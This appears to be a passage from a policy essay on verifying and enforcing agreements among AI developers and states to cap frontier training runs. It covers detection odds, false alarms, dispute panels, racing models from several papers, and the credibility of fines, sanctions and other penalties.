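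Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators such as METR as one way to detect cheating sooner, because these evaluators can see models before release. Defectors are likely to take longer to reveal it. The Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes ran for about ten years or more before defectors exposed them. At that pace, a six-month agreement would end long before a defector exposed any cheating.

### When most alarms are false

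Suppose that 5% of the parties to an agreement cheat, and that the three checks catch 66% of the cheats but wrongly flag 10% of the honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cheats | 33 | 17 |
| 950 honest parties | 95 | 855 |

Only 33 of the 128 alarms, about 26%, are real. Each additional check adds false alarms, so three independent checks that each wrongly flag 3.5% of honest parties will together flag about 10%. If inspectors waited until two of the three checks flagged the same party, about 76% of alarms would be real, but inspectors would catch only 22% of cheats, far too few to deter A.

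It would be better to investigate each alarm and punish only the violations that the investigation confirms. Suppose follow-up inspections confirm 90% of the real violations that set off an alarm and wrongly confirm 2% of false alarms. Inspectors would still catch 59% of cheats, and 94% of the violations they confirmed would be real.

In this example, a challenge inspection would find nothing about three times out of four. A government that had to accuse its rival publicly each time would soon stop requesting them, which is another reason to let unusual data trigger inspections automatically.

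Punishing honest companies by mistake also weakens deterrence, because a company that may lose L anyway gives up less by cheating. If f is the chance that inspectors wrongly punish an honest company, the condition becomes:

p > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

If f is 10%, the threshold in the example rises from 40% to 46%. The follow-up inspection cuts f to 0.2%, which brings the threshold back to almost exactly 40%.

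### Who judges the evidence

A will deny a violation and B may want an excuse to leave the agreement, so neither should have the final say on whether A cheated. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and no neutral body had the power to settle the question. In 2019 the United States withdrew and the treaty ended.

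A panel of engineers with no stake in either company could do better, if the agreement set the standard of proof in advance. The standard should rise with the severity of the response. A 26% chance of a violation is enough to justify asking for more logs. But if a mistaken response would do three times as much harm as a justified one would do good, the panel should be more than 75% sure of a violation before responding that way.

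The panel would also need a deadline, because A's whole fleet could finish a forbidden run in about two weeks. While the panel decides, A could switch off the disputed chips. Idling 16,000 chips for ten days would cost about $8 million at $2 per chip per hour. B could pay this if the panel cleared A, which would give B a reason not to raise alarms carelessly.

### What rivals should know about each other

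So far, better information has always helped. Two groups of researchers have built formal models in which it can make disaster more likely.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that two companies develop at a constant speed until each decides to stop, after which it can't restart. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Further development by the leading company may cause a disaster that ends both companies' profits, but once both have stopped, they can sell what they have without this risk. In this model, monitoring lets a company see that its rival has stopped, but does not catch anyone breaking a promise.

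If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because the first to stop knows the other will notice and follow. If each takes a long time to learn that the other has stopped, the first to stop may fall behind for a long time. It is then possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain.

The model represents trust as the probability that the rival is rational, as opposed to a company that will never stop. There are three zones:

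- **Low trust.** Neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust.** Rational companies may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **High trust.** Two rational companies will probably stop. If the odds that a rival is rational are three times the minimum for this zone, the chance that they race forever is at most one in nine.

With the paper's illustrative values and an average delay of two time units, trust is low below about 9% and high above about 17%. Both thresholds are low because disaster in the example arrives after an average of one time unit, so there is little to gain from racing.

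In the middle zone, faster news can make it harder for two companies to stop together. If they have agreed to stop on the same day, each may prefer to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped, and faster confirmation reduces what it loses by waiting. In the same example, with trust at about 8%, the companies cannot stop together once the average delay falls below 2.3 time units. They can do so again when the delay falls below about 0.6, because a company that stops first can then count on a quick response.

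Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down has a similar structure. If every developer makes such an offer, each may wait for the others to go first. A fixed starting date helps only if no developer can gain much by first checking whether the others have slowed down, so it should come with monitoring that produces results within days.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that several teams run only once. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of caution. The team with the highest capability minus caution builds the first powerful AI, and the more cautious that team was, the more likely its AI is to be safe. "Enmity" measures how much a team dislikes another team's success, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster).

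The chance of disaster depends on what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give:

| Enmity | Range of capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A wide range means that skill matters more than cutting corners. In the first row, the danger is greatest when teams know everyone's capability, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. In the second row, knowing everyone's capability is safer than each team knowing only its own. Ignorance is safest in both rows, but it is hardly an option for AI companies because they would have to be unaware of their own capability. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it.

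The models reach different conclusions partly because they differ in what companies learn about their rivals and whether they can respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, while in *Racing to Ruin*, companies learn whether a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh note that the 2013 model is static, so no team can watch what another does and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can respond by speeding up again, which is why early news of a rival's progress helps to keep both of them slow.

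Neither result is a good argument against verification, but together they suggest limiting what it reveals. B needs to know quickly whether A has kept to the cap, but not that A's best model is only three weeks behind B's, which might tempt B to cut corners. A neutral body could avoid that risk by reporting only on compliance. For the same reason, published assessments of how fast a company is improving, like METR's of Anthropic, are harder to justify, though the public has other reasons to want them.

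Another way to deter cheating is to make it less rewarding. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two causes of racing: companies compete for a prize, and each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Competition matters a great deal whichever cause is removed first. Removing it alone eliminates about 91% of the extra risk that racing adds, and it would still account for about 39% of that original extra risk if companies already took the whole danger into account. In the earlier example, halving A's gain from 10 to 5 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter A from 40% to 25%. Companies could reduce the gain from cheating by sharing some of the profits from the next generation of models, if competition law allowed it.

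### The chance of catching a hidden project

Published assessments cover how large a hidden project could be in more detail than how likely inspectors are to catch it. The most optimistic assessment, from AI Frontiers, compares an unapproved training run under whole-lab inspection to a plane trying to leave a runway without the control tower noticing. The comparison suits a declared data centre, where inspectors are already present, but is little help in judging whether they would find an undeclared site.

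A Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) post on covert projects predicts that inspectors would find the vast majority of existing chips under MIRI's treaty and nearly all new ones. Its guess is that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would still escape. That range is too wide to settle whether A and B's cap is enforceable. At the low end, all the hidden chips in the world would need about nine and a half months to complete one forbidden run. At the high end, they could complete 15 such runs at once in 90 days, though they would probably belong to many different owners. The post also predicts that the number of hidden chips would fall as they wear out.

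Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out even a hidden site with 100,000 chips. They add that the size of the smallest site that states could reliably find depends on how well intelligence agencies combine their methods, which is hard to judge from public information.

None of these assessments gives a probability to compare with A's 40% threshold. As a rough starting point, the earlier arithmetic on leaks gave an 18% chance that one of 20 insiders reports a hidden site. All the other checks together would then need a 27% chance of finding the site to bring the total to 40%. Chip registers, electricity records and satellites might well achieve this for 16,000 chips in one building. They probably wouldn't if the same chips were split among three buildings and insiders were too frightened to talk.

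### Penalties that a cheat would believe in

The other half of the calculation is L, which depends on what the other parties would really do:

| Response | Between companies | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Credible, but often a small loss | Credible, but easy to deny |
| Resuming development | Credible unless the rivals fear the race too much | The same |
| Fines | Credible if each company pays a deposit in advance | Each state can fine its own companies |
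| Loss of chips | Needs a government or a supplier | Credible |
| Sanctions | Not available | Credible if they are not already in force |

Publicity about a violation would embarrass A and might lead to lawsuits from investors it had misled. But customers might still buy A's model if it was better. Publicity is most useful when it leads to other penalties, such as an investigation by a regulator.

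If A cheats, B can punish it by resuming development, which requires no one's permission and doesn't break competition law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses this punishment. But A loses only what the agreement was worth to it. If the agreement was worth 3 to A and the gain from cheating was 10, inspectors would need a 77% chance of catching A to deter it.

The threat also depends on B being willing to race. In the model, a company that faces a high enough risk of disaster won't race forever, but fear of that disaster can then be enough to keep both companies pacing. Real companies, however, may disagree about the risk. If B thinks racing would be catastrophic and A doesn't, A may correctly expect B not to respond if A cheats.

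False alarms are another problem. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* supports pacing with the threat of a permanent race after any departure, but its model assumes that monitoring can be late and is never wrong. Suppose instead that inspectors have a 10% chance each quarter of wrongly accusing each honest company. Two honest companies would then have a 34% chance of ending their six-month agreement by mistake. A milder response would be to wait until the panel confirms A's violation, then let B carry out one training run as large as A's forbidden one.

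**Fines.** Rearranging the deterrence condition shows how large a fine has to be:

L > G × (1 − p) / p

If a forbidden model is worth $1 billion to A, the fine must exceed about $520 million when inspectors catch 66% of cheats, $1.5 billion when they catch 40%, and $4.6 billion when they catch 18%. Each company could deposit the money with a neutral holder in advance, so that B wouldn't have to collect it from an unwilling A. The deposit works only if the agreement is lawful, and American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the likely harm. A statute could set higher fines, but a company whose government is helping it cheat has little reason to fear them.

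Losing its chips would both punish A for cheating and make the cheating unlikely to succeed. The MIRI post calls the first effect deterrence by punishment and the second deterrence by denial. B can't take A's chips away alone, and if it joined other developers in asking Nvidia to stop supplying A, the request could look like an illegal boycott. A government could order A to switch off its chips, or let it get new ones only if it accepts inspections.

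One state can punish another's companies with trade sanctions. But the United States already limits China's access to advanced chips, so it can't deter a violation by threatening to do that. It could instead allow supervised sales while China complied and end them after a confirmed violation. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure to restore the sanctions in 2025.

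MIRI's treaty goes further by allowing members to destroy a violator's AI infrastructure as a last resort. The post argues that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everybody would be willing to do this, but concedes that the political will does not exist today. If the United States or China threatened to bomb the other's data centres over a breach of A and B's six-month cap, the threat would not be credible, because carrying it out would risk nuclear war over a few months' lead.
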